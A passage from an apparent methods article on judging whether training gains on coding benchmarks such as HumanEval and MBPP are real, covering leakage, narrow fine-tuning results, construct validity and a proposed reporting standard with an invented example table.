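| HumanEval up, MBPP flat | A checkpoint chosen for its HumanEval score; practice on HumanEval's format; leaked HumanEval problems; a real but narrow skill | Sample several programs per problem, try reworded prompts and search the training data |
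| MBPP up, HumanEval flat | Practice on MBPP's phrasing or prompts; leaked MBPP tasks; a HumanEval score with no room to rise | Try other MBPP prompts and reworded tasks, and check how many HumanEval problems were still unsolved |
| All four up, new problems flat | Leakage of both sets; many semantic duplicates; new problems that are too few, too hard or of another kind | Calculate the smallest gain the new set could detect, then write new problems as easy as the old ones |
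| All four and new problems up | Real improvement; new problems that resemble the training data | Confirm the problems' dates, repeat the training with other seeds and try a different kind of programming task |

The causes can also combine. Leaked HumanEval problems and practice on easy exercises could both have contributed to the uneven gains that Matton and colleagues saw with Evol-Instruct.

### When disagreement is not a fault

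Requiring gains on every benchmark can also be too strict. Suppose a real improvement has a 70% chance of raising HumanEval, and the other probabilities are the same as in the example. The chance that all four scores rise is then 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 40%. Requiring a gain on new problems as well reduces it to 24%, so that rule would reject about three-quarters of the methods that work.

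Other methods teach a real but narrow skill. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on three Django tasks, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on code kept out of its training.

| Fine-tuned on | Writing a whole method | Completing a method | Repairing a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
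| Nothing further | 52.9% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Repair | 55.7% | 51.3% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| Completion | 19.8% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 15.0% |

The repair model more than doubled its score on its own task, with no visible drop elsewhere. It is a better choice than the original for repairing Django code, although there is no sign that it became better at programming in general. The completion model would be a poor choice for anything except completion. The researchers attribute its low scores on the other two Django tasks to overfitting to the output format.

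The repair model's gain on fresh code suggests that it learned a specialised skill, at least within Django, rather than overfitting to the benchmark. But a model that had learned only HumanEval's layout would also do well on new problems in that layout, so researchers have to ask whether anyone needs the skill outside the benchmark. The paper recommends having people try the model on the actual task for narrow uses, and using a varied set of benchmarks for research on training methods.

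Testing a model on more benchmarks doesn't necessarily justify a broader claim about its abilities. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmarks that developers used for three leading models. Of the eight benchmarks whose measures they could assess, seven report the share of tasks passed. Even if these benchmarks agree, they may provide little evidence about other parts of software development, such as designing a system or reviewing someone else's code.

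### A reporting standard

A paper that claims a training method improves programming should do the following:

1. Grade the same programs on the same tasks for each base and plus score, and state the number of tasks, the prompt format and the decoding method.
2. Give the number of problems solved before and after training, as well as the percentages.
3. Report how many problems the model gained and lost on each benchmark, with a paired test, and publish the result for every problem.
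4. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run.
5. Name the data used to choose checkpoints, prompts and training settings, and say how many candidates were compared.
6. Describe how the training data was checked for copies and semantic duplicates, and what the checks found.
7. Include a control benchmark that played no part in those choices and a set of problems published after the model's training data ends.

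The first three items need no extra training and make it possible to count false passes. Repeating the training takes more compute, and using three seeds would have raised the reward experiment from 20 runs to 60. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, averaging over three seeds reduces the standard error of a difference between two methods from 2.1 to 1.2 points. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

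The sixth item requires more than a statement that developers filtered the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several current filters to the semantic duplicates they had found for MBPP, and together the filters removed only 0.57%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for routine reports on decontamination and for scores adjusted for leaked problems. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance, because a model that is mostly guessing may not show a real gain.

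Researchers should also decide before the final runs what would count as agreement. SHELF's developers set their rule after they knew the result for one form of their task but before they ran the other three. The rule required rankings to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with both sets of real library data, with an interval above zero, in at least three of the four forms.

The table shows what a report of one training run might look like, with invented results.

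| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164) | 120 | 131 | 16 | 5 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval+ (164) | 108 | 116 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| MBPP (378) | 290 | 301 | 31 | 20 | 0.16 |
| MBPP+ (378) | 245 | 253 | 27 | 19 | 0.30 |
| New problems (160) | 52 | 55 | 13 | 10 | 0.68 |

Every score rose, but only the HumanEval gain is significant, and it might not be if HumanEval was used to choose the checkpoint. The results don't establish overfitting either, because the HumanEval gain of 6.7 points exceeds the MBPP gain of 2.9 points by only about 1.1 standard errors. It is reasonable to call the method promising, but finding out whether it works would require more seeds and more new problems.
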